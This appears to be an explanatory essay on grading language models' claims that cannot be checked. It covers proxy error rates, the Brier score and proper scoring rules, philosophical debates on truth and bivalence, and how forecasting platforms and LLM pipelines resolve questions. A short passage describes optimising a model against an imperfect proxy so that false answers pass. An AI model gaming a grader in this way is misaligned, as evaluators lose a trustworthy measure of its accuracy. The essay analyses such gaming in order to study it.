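# Proxy Metrics and Truth in Grading Language Models' Unverifiable Claims

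## Truth conditions, verification and proxies

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions. Developers and researchers grade those answers to compare models and to train them. Grading is often easy because the answer can be calculated or looked up, as with a sum or the capital of Peru. But models also give probabilities for events late in this century, describe people who left almost no records, and estimate what a law would have done if a government had passed it. These statements are true or false, but nobody can look up which they are.

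An *unverifiable claim* is true or false, but the evaluator cannot check it at the time of grading, whether temporarily or permanently. An evaluator who must still score the claim has to measure something else, such as its agreement with a prediction market, a stored answer or a second model's opinion. Each of these proxies tracks the truth under some conditions but not others.

### Four claims nobody can grade today

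1. A nuclear weapon will be detonated in war before 2100.
2. More than 40 people attended a village meeting in 1612 whose records burned.
3. A US mask mandate in April 2020 would have prevented at least 50,000 deaths that year.
4. A named senator privately expected to lose an election.

The nuclear claim is true if at least one nuclear weapon is detonated as an act of war between now and the end of 2099. A single such detonation would confirm the claim within hours, but showing that it is false would take the rest of the century. Until then, people can only offer opinions about it. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, covers the period to 2050. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 502 people was 25%.

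The village claim, an invented example, is true if 41 or more people came to the meeting. Everyone who could have counted them is dead, and any list the clerk made has burned.

The mask claim is true if at least 50,000 fewer people would have died in the United States in 2020 had the federal government ordered mask-wearing in April, with everything up to that point unchanged. The government gave no such order, so the number of deaths under it can only be estimated, and published estimates fall both above and below the 50,000 threshold. *Preventing COVID-19 Fatalities* (Renne, Roussellet and Schwenkler, 2020) calculated that a federal mandate from 17 April would have prevented more than 140,000 deaths by 30 November. *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic* (Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf, 2020) estimated that a mandate for employees of public businesses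 from 14 March would have prevented roughly 19,000 to 47,000 deaths by the end of May. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reported the forecasts of 22 people with strong track records, who were asked in August 2020 and gave a median estimate of about 30,000 fewer deaths that year under a federal mandate.

The figures cover different mandates and periods, so they do not directly contradict one another, but none of them is a measurement. Renne and colleagues assumed that a mandate cuts transmission by 42%, based on the assumptions that a typical mask filters out 85% of particles and that half the population wears one. Comparing states with and without mandates also has problems. *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths* identifies two: unobserved confounders (other differences between states that also affect deaths) and possible reverse causation, in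 which rising deaths lead states to adopt the policy.

The claim about the senator is true if the senator thought at the time that defeat was more likely than victory. A gloomy aide or a cancelled victory party would be evidence. The senator could also tell a reporter, but politicians have reasons not to answer such questions candidly, and no outsider can check the answer against what the senator thought.

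### What makes a claim true

The *truth condition* of a statement is what the world must be like for the statement to be true, whether or not anyone can find out. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, gave the classic pattern for writing one down:

> "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The equivalence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" is not empty. The quotation marks make the left side a name for the sentence, while the right side uses the sentence to describe snow. The general form is "X is true if and only if p", where p is any sentence and X is a name for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that Tarski treated each such equivalence as a partial definition of truth and required an adequate definition to yield all of them. He named this requirement Convention T.

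By this pattern, the village claim "More than 40 people attended the meeting" is true if and only if more than 40 people attended the meeting. This condition involves only the people and the meeting, not a clerk, list or historian. The fire therefore changed what anyone could learn about the attendance, but not how many people attended. Some philosophers deny that a claim can be true if no possible check could establish it. Tarski stated that his definition implies nothing about when a person may assert a sentence, and he agreed with critics that it provides no general test for identifying true sentences. One of his own examples, "The first sentence written by Plato is true," resembles the village claim because nobody knows which sentence Plato wrote first.

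Tarski's definition of truth is rigorous only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and it applies approximately to everyday language. If 40 people sat through a meeting and one more put his head round the door, whether 41 "attended" depends on what the word means, and finding an attendance list would not resolve the question. Evaluators of language models constantly meet this problem in the wording of questions, and it is distinct from the problem of missing evidence.

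Truth is easily confused with verification, justification and acceptance. Verifying a claim means carrying out a check that settles it, being justified in making it means having good grounds for it, and accepting it means treating it as true. Suppose 43 people came to a village meeting in 1612. The clerk who counted them verified the number, but nobody can repeat the count. A tourist who guesses "more than 40" is right but has no justification. A careful historian who knows that similar villages drew about 25 people to their meetings has good grounds for estimating the same here, but is wrong. If every guidebook then prints the historian's figure, people will accept a falsehood, and a language model trained on the guidebooks will probably repeat it.

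Even careful technical writing can blur these distinctions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether truth can be detected from a model's internal workings, counts a statement as *true* when the model's own knowledge supports it with a probability above some threshold. The paper italicizes the word to show that it differs from the ordinary one. The definition concerns the model's grounds for a statement, so if a model were trained on guidebooks that wrongly said "only 25 people attended", that statement would count as *true*.

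### Why some claims escape checking

Some claims, like the nuclear claim, can't be checked yet because the outcome isn't settled, but an evaluator can eventually check them by waiting. When the evidence is lost, as with the village, waiting doesn't help, though a second copy of a lost list occasionally turns up. Private facts are accessible to only one person. Counterfactual claims concern events that did not happen, so even a complete archive would not show how those events would have gone. Other claims are too expensive to check. For example, finding out whether each of a thousand published experiments would give the same result again would require paying for a thousand experiments.

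Lehmann (2024), *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews ways to reward honest answers that nobody can verify. It classifies questions by who can observe the answer and when. Long-term forecasts share a class with self-reports and causal effects, because the person asking may not live to see the outcome. Lehmann separates out questions whose answers arrive only when the reward has become worthless. For example, someone whom a firm pays only after the end of the quarter, and only if the firm survives, has an incentive to report a zero risk of bankruptcy. The nuclear claim partly shares this problem, because a forecaster who predicted a large nuclear war could hardly expect to collect the reward if it happened.

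Claims with no correct answer differ from claims whose answer can't be checked. "The mandate would have been worth the loss of liberty" is, on its face, a value judgement, and more data about 2020 would not settle it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a research literature that treats truth that is inaccessible, costly to access or subjective as one problem. That grouping makes sense for paying people to report what they think, since in every case the payer can only compare reports with one another. But it hides a difference that matters for grading truth. An evaluator who marks the village claim as wrong may be making a mistake that nobody will ever discover, whereas on a pure question of value there may be no fact to be mistaken about.

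### Proxies and their failures

A *proxy* is a checkable quantity that an evaluator grades in place of truth. The evaluator fixes a rule (the answer matches the stored one, say, or a second model approves of it) and marks by that rule. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) offers a compact way to describe how good such a rule is. Let y be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let z be 1 if the claim passes the proxy and 0 if it does not. Two error rates then describe the proxy:

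- e₁ = Pr(z = 0 given y = 1), the share of true claims that the evaluator marks wrong;
- e₀ = Pr(z = 1 given y = 0), the share of false claims that the evaluator marks right.

If true and false claims pass equally often (1 − e₁ = e₀), the mark carries no information about truth, and no later calculation can add any.

A proxy with e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.1 rejects 30% of true claims and passes 10% of false ones. If half of 100 claims are true, it passes 35 true claims and 5 false ones, so seven in eight of the claims that pass are true. If the error rates stay the same on a harder subject, where only 10 of 100 claims are true, it passes 7 true claims and 9 false ones, so most of the claims that pass are false.

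*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that made both kinds of error. It looked for matching strings of text and for phrases of refusal, and was right 68.8% of the time. It failed to recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial, so a model that correctly rejected an invented illness could be marked wrong. It also missed cautiously worded fabrications. The researchers replaced it with a combination of programmed checks and a language model, which agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 sampled items. They disclose that the reviewer was one of the authors. Benchmark builders call labels like the improved ones *ground truth*, meaning that the benchmark treats them as the correct answers, but they can still be wrong.

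Developers *optimise against a proxy* when they train a model for a high proxy score, or generate many answers and keep the best-scoring one. The resulting answers differ from the batch on which an evaluator measured e₁ and e₀, so the old error rates need not hold. This failure is harder to foresee than the others. If e₀ = 0.1, a single false answer has a 10% chance of passing. If a model produces ten false answers to the same question and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

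People do this too. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect one's score than to work out the weather. Lehmann gives an example from schemes that pay people for giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the others will, does better to write "lynx", so a reward meant to draw out people's knowledge leads this player to withhold some of it.

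### The Brier score and the missing outcome

Brier's remedy for forecasters was a better scoring rule. In its common modern form, the *Brier score* of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles both figures and makes 2 the worst possible score. On that scale, ten real forecasts averaged 0.19. A forecaster who gave the ten-day rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have averaged 0.42.

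The score's main virtue is that it leaves nothing to gain by misstating one's opinion. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and states p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. With a belief of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, claiming certainty gives 0.20, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. If the score were instead the plain distance between p and o, an honest 0.8 would have an expected score of 0.32, while a false claim of certainty would have a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.20, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

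A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score for stating one's real probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score, as is true of the Brier score. They treat higher scores as better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better.

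Calculating the score still requires o. If a model gives the village claim a probability of 0.8, its score is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. If the records burned and o is unknown, the score can't be calculated. The expected score doesn't solve this, because calculating it requires q, and the only q available is the model's own p. Setting q = p makes the expected score p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0 and 1, so a model graded this way would do best by being certain of everything.

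Lehmann points out that a proper rule keeps its incentives even if the evaluator checks only some claims, because multiplying every expected score by the same chance of a check does not change which answer is best. For example, an evaluator could collect honest probabilities for ten studies by announcing that one of them, chosen at random, will be replicated. This helps when checking every claim is impractical. It does not help with the village claim, where the chance of a check is zero, or when the chance depends on the answer, as with the firm that pays only if it survives.

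If a proxy replaces o, the rule still produces a score, but it rewards predictions of the proxy. With the earlier proxy (e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.1), a claim whose real probability is 0.8 passes with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Against the proxy, a forecast of 0.8 has a worse expected score (about 0.29) than a forecast of 0.58 (about 0.24), but against the truth it has a better one (0.16 versus 0.21). *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns of the same effect in weather records, where noise in the verification data can lead to the wrong choice of best forecast. An evaluator who knew both error rates could undo the distortion, since (0.58 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.8. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* assumes both rates are known in its simplest setting, but measuring them directly requires a sample of claims whose truth someone has already checked.

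## Can a claim be true if nobody can ever check it?

An evaluator who applies the error rates e₁ and e₀ to claims about lost records or distant events assumes that every such claim has a truth value, y. Philosophers call the assumption that every statement is either true or false *bivalence*, and some reject it for claims nobody can check. Some of their arguments apply to any claim that evidence can't settle, while others apply only to claims about the future or about events that never happened.

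### The verification principle

The logical positivists, a movement of philosophers and scientists that began in Vienna in the 1920s, held that a statement has meaning only if it is true or false by definition, as in arithmetic, or if some possible observation would verify it. This is their *verification principle*. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, applied it to old disputes about reality, such as whether the external world is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) quotes his verdict that both the claim that it is real and the denial of that claim are "devoid of cognitive content".

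The principle is meaningless by its own standard. It is not true by definition, since people who understand all its words dispute it, and no observation would verify it. A positivist can answer that it is a recommendation about how to use language, not a statement of fact. Carnap treated the dispute over realism similarly, replacing it with a practical decision about which language to use. But an evaluator may decline the recommendation, and then has no reason left to call the village claim meaningless.

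Someone who accepts the principle must still decide who has to be able to check a claim, and when. Anyone in the room in 1612 could have counted the people there, so the village claim passes if it is enough that someone could have checked it at some time. It fails only if the check must still be possible today.

### Dummett's argument from understanding

The British philosopher Michael Dummett gave a subtler argument. Dummett accepted that people understand sentences about events that left no trace, but doubted that such a sentence could be true if nobody could ever detect its truth. Philosophers call this kind of truth *verification-transcendent*. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

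1. People learn what a statement means from the way others use it.
2. People who understand a statement must be able to show their understanding in the way they use it. Otherwise two speakers could agree in everything they did with a sentence and still mean different things by it.
3. Speakers can respond only to conditions they can detect. They agree with a statement when they see evidence for it, disagree when they see evidence against it, and suspend judgement when they see neither.
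4. A condition that could hold without anyone being able to detect it makes no difference to these responses, so nobody could learn it from use or show a grasp of it.
5. Understanding a statement therefore cannot consist in knowing a condition of that kind.

Dummett wrote that the meaning of a mathematical statement "determines and is exhaustively determined by its use", and extended this thesis to all statements. He compared a statement to a chess piece, whose powers consist entirely in its role in the game.

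A historian who understands the village claim will look for a clerk's list, and will drop an estimate of 45 if the list has 30 names. But if no trace survives, nothing the historian does depends on whether 43 people came or 38. If Dummett is right, calling the claim "true" can't mean more than evidence could in principle support, and nothing guarantees that evidence will support either the claim or its denial. So, unlike a *realist*, Dummett's *anti-realist* does not assume that every such statement is either true or false (bivalence).

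Refusing to assert that the village claim is either true or false is different from asserting that it is neither. Anti-realists usually adopt intuitionistic logic, which grew out of a school of mathematics that equates truth with proof. In this logic, nobody may assert "S or not S" without a way of establishing one side. The anti-realist can say only that we currently have no warrant for asserting "more than 40 people attended, or they did not". Under Dummett's argument, then, an evaluator isn't entitled to assume that y is 1 or 0, but can't use the argument to give the claim a third mark, "no truth value", either.

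Realists also commit themselves to less than it may seem. Wright (1981) points out in *Dummett and Revisionism* that someone who accepts bivalence for statements we cannot always decide must admit only that we cannot guarantee that every truth is decidable. Concluding that there could be truths beyond all verification takes a further step, which an intuitionist would question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett saw a series of independent debates about different subjects, so a person might be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past.

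### What realists reply

One reply is that people understand sentences by understanding the words in them. They can understand "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock" because they learned "sneeze" from sneezes they heard and "night" from nights they lived through. They learned "attended" and "more than 40" the same way, at gatherings where they could count the people. Anti-realists accept that we understand such a sentence but argue that we stretch the word "true" too far when we assume that either the sentence or its denial must be true.

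Realists can support their view with the sentence "The number of dinosaurs on Earth was either odd or even." Most people find it trivially true, although nobody will ever know which alternative holds. If it is true, one of the alternatives is true even though nobody can detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people could learn to think this way from coins and lotteries, where they say "heads or tails" before they know which. An anti-realist can object that a coin soon lands, whereas nobody will ever count the dinosaurs. But the anti-realist then has to withhold assent from "odd or even", which is hard to accept.

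Other realists attack the second premise, that understanding must be visible in use. The psychologist Wim De Neys studied arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels". Most university students say that the conclusion does not follow, though it does. Yet their skin conductance, eye movements and slower responses suggest they notice a conflict between the logic and what they know about boats. People may thus grasp more than their answers reveal. Experiments on where infants look suggest that four-month-olds represent a partly hidden object as continuing behind the barrier. These findings weaken the demand that understanding be fully visible in speech, but they do less to establish that a claim can be true beyond all evidence, because a researcher can measure skin conductance and anyone can lift the barrier.

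For claims about the past, realists have a more specific reply, based on what Dummett called *truth-value links*. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, written for students of Dummett's 1969 article, gives an example. If "Dummett is in his college room" is true at some time in 1969, then "Dummett was in his college room last year" is true in 1970. The link holds even if a bomb destroys all evidence of his movements in December. So someone who understands the present tense and the link can grasp how a past-tense statement could be true without evidence. If a villager in 1612 could truly say "More than 40 people are here", then "More than 40 people were there" is true now, even if all the evidence has since burned.

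Dummett's anti-realists accept the link but interpret it through the evidence available at each time. One, whom Dummett calls T, imagines all the histories compatible with present evidence. The village claim is either true or false in every such history, but which one varies between histories, so T calls neither answer true outright. Another, G, denies that it makes sense to suppose that something happened and left no evidence. Both positions have a drawback. *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* explains that a true past-tense statement can later become undecidable, and the anti-realist of the 1969 article may then no longer assume that it has a definite truth value. If a clerk counted 43 people and the list and all memory of it later disappeared, the claim would lose its guarantee of a definite truth value, although nothing about the meeting had changed.

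The link gives the realist a strong case about the village because a person in the room could have counted. It does not help with the mask claim because there was no mandate, so nobody could ever have truly said "The mandate is now preventing deaths".

### Fitch's paradox

Many anti-realists hold that if a statement is true, someone could know it. A proof published by the logician Frederic Fitch in 1963 shows that this modest-looking principle has an absurd consequence. Fitch learned of the proof from an anonymous referee in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), researchers discovered sixty years later that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

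In the proof, p stands for any statement, Kp means "someone at some time knows that p", ¬ means "not", and ◇ means "it is possible that". The principle is p → ◇Kp, which means that if p is true, it is possible that someone at some time knows it.

1. Suppose that there is a truth nobody ever knows: p and ¬Kp. For example, the number of dinosaurs was odd, and nobody ever knows it.
2. This whole conjunction is true, so by the principle someone could know it: ◇K(p and ¬Kp).
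3. Suppose that someone did know it: K(p and ¬Kp).
4. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so Kp and K¬Kp.
5. People can know only what is true, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp.
6. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other, so the supposition in step 3 is false. The reasoning used only logic and the meaning of "know", so the supposition is false in every possible situation: ¬◇K(p and ¬Kp).
7. This contradicts step 2. If the principle holds, there is no truth that nobody ever knows, so for every truth, someone at some time knows it.

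A realist can accept the proof and reject the principle. It is not very disturbing that nobody could know "The number of dinosaurs was odd and nobody ever knows it", since learning the first half would make the second half false. Defenders of the principle have looked for a flaw in the proof, or for a weaker principle that the proof does not refute.

Timothy Williamson suggested that anti-realists use intuitionistic logic, which allows the conclusion "there is no unknown truth" but blocks the last step to "every truth is known". This avoids the worst result, but it still follows that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is not true. In the dinosaur example, if nobody ever knows whether the number was odd, then it was not odd, and it is also not the case that it was not odd. That is a contradiction, so the anti-realist must deny that there is any statement that nobody ever knows to be true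 or false. The anti-realist may still say "not every statement gets decided", which is a weaker claim in intuitionistic logic. Critics ask why anyone should prefer that wording to simply saying that some questions never get an answer.

Dorothy Edgington proposed that the knower could be in a different possible situation from the one they know about. Someone in a situation where a count took place might know that, in ours, the number was odd and nobody knew it. Williamson objected that such a thinker has no causal contact with our situation, so it is unclear how their thoughts could be about it in particular. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that "someone knows" changes its subject inside "it is possible that", because it then covers merely possible people. Williamson replied that Kvanvig had confused a phrase whose reference depends on who uses it with one whose reference varies between possible situations.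 JC Beall accepted that some contradictions about knowledge may be true, which undermines step 6 but requires a different logic.

Dummett restricted the principle to basic statements and built up the truth of complex ones from them. Neil Tennant restricted it to statements that someone could know without contradiction. This excludes the troublesome conjunction, and critics complained that avoiding the paradox was the only reason for the exclusion. Tennant defended his version by arguing that Fitch's proof reveals at most statements that are unknowable because of their logical form, whereas realists and anti-realists disagree about whether some subject matter is beyond knowledge. A claim whose records are lost, such as "More than 40 people attended", does not have Fitch's form, so the proof doesn't show that it could be an unknowable truth.

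### Forecasts and the open future

Aristotle raised a separate difficulty in chapter 9 of *De interpretatione*. If it is already true that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, nobody seems able to prevent it, and if it is already false, nobody seems able to bring it about. Philosophers call statements about events that may or may not occur *future contingents*. Frost and Knuuttila (2025), in *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents*, trace the whole later debate to this chapter, in which Aristotle asks whether future contingents are an exception to the rule that one of two contradictory statements is true and the other false.

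*Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (MacFarlane, 2003) describes two conflicting intuitions. Suppose a sea battle and a peaceful day are both objectively possible tomorrow, and Jake asserts today that there will be a battle. Nothing today favours one future over the other, so it seems wrong to call his assertion either true or false. The next day, when a sea battle is under way, Sally tells Jake that his assertion turned out to be true, and her reasoning seems faultless.

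The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave such assertions a third value, "indeterminate". His truth tables then make "There will be a battle or there will not" indeterminate as well, although one or the other must happen. Changing the tables can't fix this, because if a battle and an eclipse are both indeterminate, any table must give "a battle or no eclipse" the same value as "a battle or no battle", but only the second is certain.

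Richmond Thomason avoided the problem with an approach called *supervaluation*, which considers whole future histories. A statement is true if it is true in every possible future, false if it is false in every one, and otherwise neither. "A battle or no battle" is true because it holds in every future, even though neither half is true by itself. *Future Contingents and Aristotle's Fantasy* (2007) objects that bivalence seems to follow anyway: either p or not-p; if p, then "p" is true; if not-p, then "p" is false; so "p" is true or false. The step from p to "'p' is true" is half of Tarski's pattern for truth, so a supervaluationist who rejects it gives up something that looks obvious.

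On another theory, many futures are possible, but one of them is the future that will actually happen. Its critics Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green called this future the "thin red line". *A future for the thin red line* (2012) traces the inspiration to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who argued that God's foreknowledge is compatible with human freedom. On the thin red line theory, Jake's assertion is already true or false, and he can only wait to find out which. MacFarlane objects that if the other branches will definitely not happen, they are not real possibilities. A defender can answer that something that will not happen may still be possible. David Lewis went further and rejected branching. He held that each possible world has only one future, though other worlds match ours up to now and diverge later.

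MacFarlane proposes that an assertion's truth depends on when someone assesses it. The assessor considers only the futures that pass through both the moment of assertion and the moment of assessment. Jake's assertion is neither true nor false when assessed today, but true when assessed during the battle. Gareth Evans had objected to such views, arguing that a speaker needs a single standard of correctness to aim at. MacFarlane compares assertion to a game of rock-paper-scissors with several players, in which the same move can beat one opponent and lose to another. He treats an assertion as a commitment to defend it when challenged. Jake must give reasons today, but tomorrow he can point at the ships. In *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation*, Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) argue that the view refutes itself even if one grants all its assumptions.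 In *The Open Future*, Todd (2021) holds instead that all future contingents are false.

We can compare the theories using a single forecast. Suppose someone asserts in 2026 that a nuclear weapon will be detonated in war before 2100, that the outcome is objectively open at that point, and that one is detonated in war in 2060.

| View | The assertion in 2026 | The right verdict on it in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
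| One actual future | True, but nobody can tell | It was true all along |
| Łukasiewicz | Indeterminate | The event happened, but the assertion was not true when made |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false | The event happened, but the assertion was not true when made |
| MacFarlane | Neither, as assessed in 2026 | True, as assessed in 2100 |
| Todd | False | The event happened, but the assertion was false when made |

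An evaluator who writes "correct" in 2100 can just mean that the predicted event happened, which all five views allow. The Brier score doesn't require a stronger sense of "correct", because its outcome term, o, records whether the event happened, not whether the forecast was true when it was made.

The choice of theory matters more for an evaluator who speaks in 2026 about the probability that the forecast "is true". If the future is open, the forecast is certainly not true yet on Thomason's view, so read literally, that probability is zero. A stated 25% makes sense as the probability that a detonation will happen. Likewise, in a proxy's error rates for open forecasts, y has to mean the eventual outcome. If the world is deterministic, only one future is possible, and the forecast is already true or false on all these views.

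### Whether "would" or "would not" must be true

Waiting supplies the missing fact about the future, but never about a mandate that no government issued. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the two classic accounts of such statements. Both start from possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. They disagree about ties. Stalnaker required a single most similar world, which makes one of these two statements true for any possible A:

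- if A had happened, C would have happened;
- if A had happened, C would not have happened.

This principle is called *conditional excluded middle*. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally similar and rejected the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives Lewis's example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true. Stalnaker replied that "similar" is vague. On one precise meaning, Bizet would have been Italian; on another, Verdi would have been French; and each precise meaning makes one of the two answers true. The statement that one or the other would have happened is therefore true even though neither answer is true on its own, as with Thomason's sea battle.

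Suppose that, among the worlds most similar to ours where the mandate began in April 2020, it prevented 48,000 deaths in some and 52,000 in others, because of small differences in who met whom. Lewis would then count both "It would have prevented at least 50,000" and "It would have prevented fewer than 50,000" as false. Stalnaker would count both as indeterminate, though he holds that one or the other must be true. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis and argues that counterfactuals do not threaten bivalence once people distinguish denying the whole conditional from denying its second half. An evaluator who follows Lewis can therefore mark the mask claim false without implying that the mandate would have prevented fewer than 50,000 deaths.

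Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* draws the more sweeping conclusion stated in its title. A 2007 blog post of the same name sets out two premises. The first is that if C might not have happened, it is false that C would have happened. The second is that if there was any chance of C not happening, however small, then C might not have happened. On these premises, even a one-in-a-million chance that the mandate would have prevented fewer than 50,000 deaths makes the mask claim false. Stalnaker defends counterfactuals by arguing that "might" usually expresses the speaker's uncertainty, so "It might not have" does not contradict "It would have".

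People's judgements of probability favour Stalnaker's account. Most people think a fair coin that nobody flipped is 50% likely to have landed heads if flipped, and 50% likely to have landed tails. The two statements can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%, as conditional excluded middle implies. On Lewis's account, both are false if heads-worlds and tails-worlds are equally similar to ours, which makes the 50% judgements hard to explain. Ordinary speech also seems to support Stalnaker, because "It's not the case that if you ate that mushroom you would live" sounds equivalent to "If you ate it, you would not live". Todd, Rabern and Schwarz re-examine this evidence in *Illusions of Commutativity*, and describe the equivalence as an illusion in the title.

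Some philosophers go beyond Stalnaker and hold that every such question has an exact answer. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* (2020) examines the idea that there is a particular number of heads that would have come up if someone had tossed a coin 1,000 times. On that view, there is also an exact number of deaths that the mandate would have prevented, and estimates of it can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense.

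### Applying the views to the four claims

The nuclear claim is the one most clearly capable of being true or false, because theories of the future disagree only about whether the forecast is already true or false before the outcome is settled.

If the senator consciously thought "I am going to lose", the senator knew it, so the claim meets the demand that every truth be knowable by someone. The claim is less secure if the senator never considered the odds. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”* discusses a person who dies without facing danger. A realist holds that the person was either brave or not, while a behaviourist, who equates bravery with acting bravely when in danger, holds that neither was true. If "expected to lose" means only that the senator would have said so if asked in confidence, the claim is a hidden counterfactual, and the dispute between Stalnaker and Lewis applies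 to it.

A realist about the past holds that the village claim has a fixed truth condition. The claim also satisfies a verificationist who requires only that someone could have counted at the time, but Dummett's anti-realist about the past does not assume that it is either true or false. An evaluator who sides with the realist can treat the burned list as missing evidence and keep y.

The mask claim is the least certain to have a truth value, because realism about the past does not settle whether it has one. Its wording leaves open how strictly the government would have enforced the mandate, and chance would have affected the number of deaths. An evaluator can reduce the difficulty by specifying the mandate and asking whether it would have lowered the *expected* number of deaths (the probability-weighted average) by at least 50,000. If all the most similar worlds share the same probabilities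 when the mandate begins, Lewis and Stalnaker agree that the revised claim is true or false, even though the exact toll would have depended on chance.

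## Grading forecasts by resolution rules and market prices

Of the four claims, only the nuclear one can be settled by waiting. Someone must still decide whether a particular explosion counts as a detonation in war, so forecasting platforms write a rule for this when they open the question. When a question stays open for decades, evaluators also need a provisional grade, which they have often taken from other forecasters' opinions.

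### Resolution criteria

A platform *resolves* a question when it declares the answer. It does so under written *resolution criteria*, which define the question's main terms, set a deadline and name a source, such as an official statistic or a consensus of news reports. The platform then grades every forecast against the answer these criteria produce.

That answer is a proxy, and it can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the criteria for the nuclear question require two governments to confirm the detonation. If a weapon destroyed a remote base and every government kept quiet, the question would resolve as "no" even though the claim was true. If two governments mistook a conventional explosion for a nuclear one, it would resolve as "yes" even though the claim was false. Dropping the requirement would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to judge the evidence. Forecasters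 would also lose a rule they could read in advance.

In 2025, Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on events, ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in a military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The criteria required a photograph or video of him in a suit by 30 June and named a consensus of credible reporting as the source, but they did not define "suit". In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit and others did not. Polymarket leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a separate cryptocurrency, and the market resolved as "no".

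Photographs clearly showed what Zelenskyy wore, but people disagreed about whether it counted as a "suit". A forecaster who gave a 95% probability to him appearing in a matching jacket and trousers was right about the clothes, but received a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. To score well, the forecaster also had to predict how reporters would describe the outfit and how the voters would interpret the reports.

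Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways. Sometimes a question's criteria give no answer, for example because the named source stops publishing. A platform can then *annul* the question, which removes it from everyone's score. Annulment avoids a wrong grade, but the questions that remain are the ones with clear evidence.

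### Automated question writing and resolution

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that people took an average of 13 minutes to carefully resolve each forecasting question, even with AI assistance. They built a system in which language models with web access write and resolve the questions.

The system starts from a news article or a company's revenue forecast. One model proposes up to seven rough questions, another adds precise criteria, and other models rate each question's quality, its ambiguity and the chance that a model could resolve it. The system keeps a question only if it gets the top rating on all three. In autumn 2025 the system drafted 14,073 questions and, after filtering and removing duplicates, kept 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

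In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had made four errors. It had answered two questions incorrectly and had answered two others that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the named sources never published the required figures. The system had annulled one of these three.

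From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver errs on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). The estimates exceed the raw 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one error and one success to the sample, which gives (3 + 1)/102 = 3.9% and (4 + 1)/102 = 4.9%. For comparison, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. In a separate review of 149 of the system's questions, outside forecasters rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although the models had given them all top marks.

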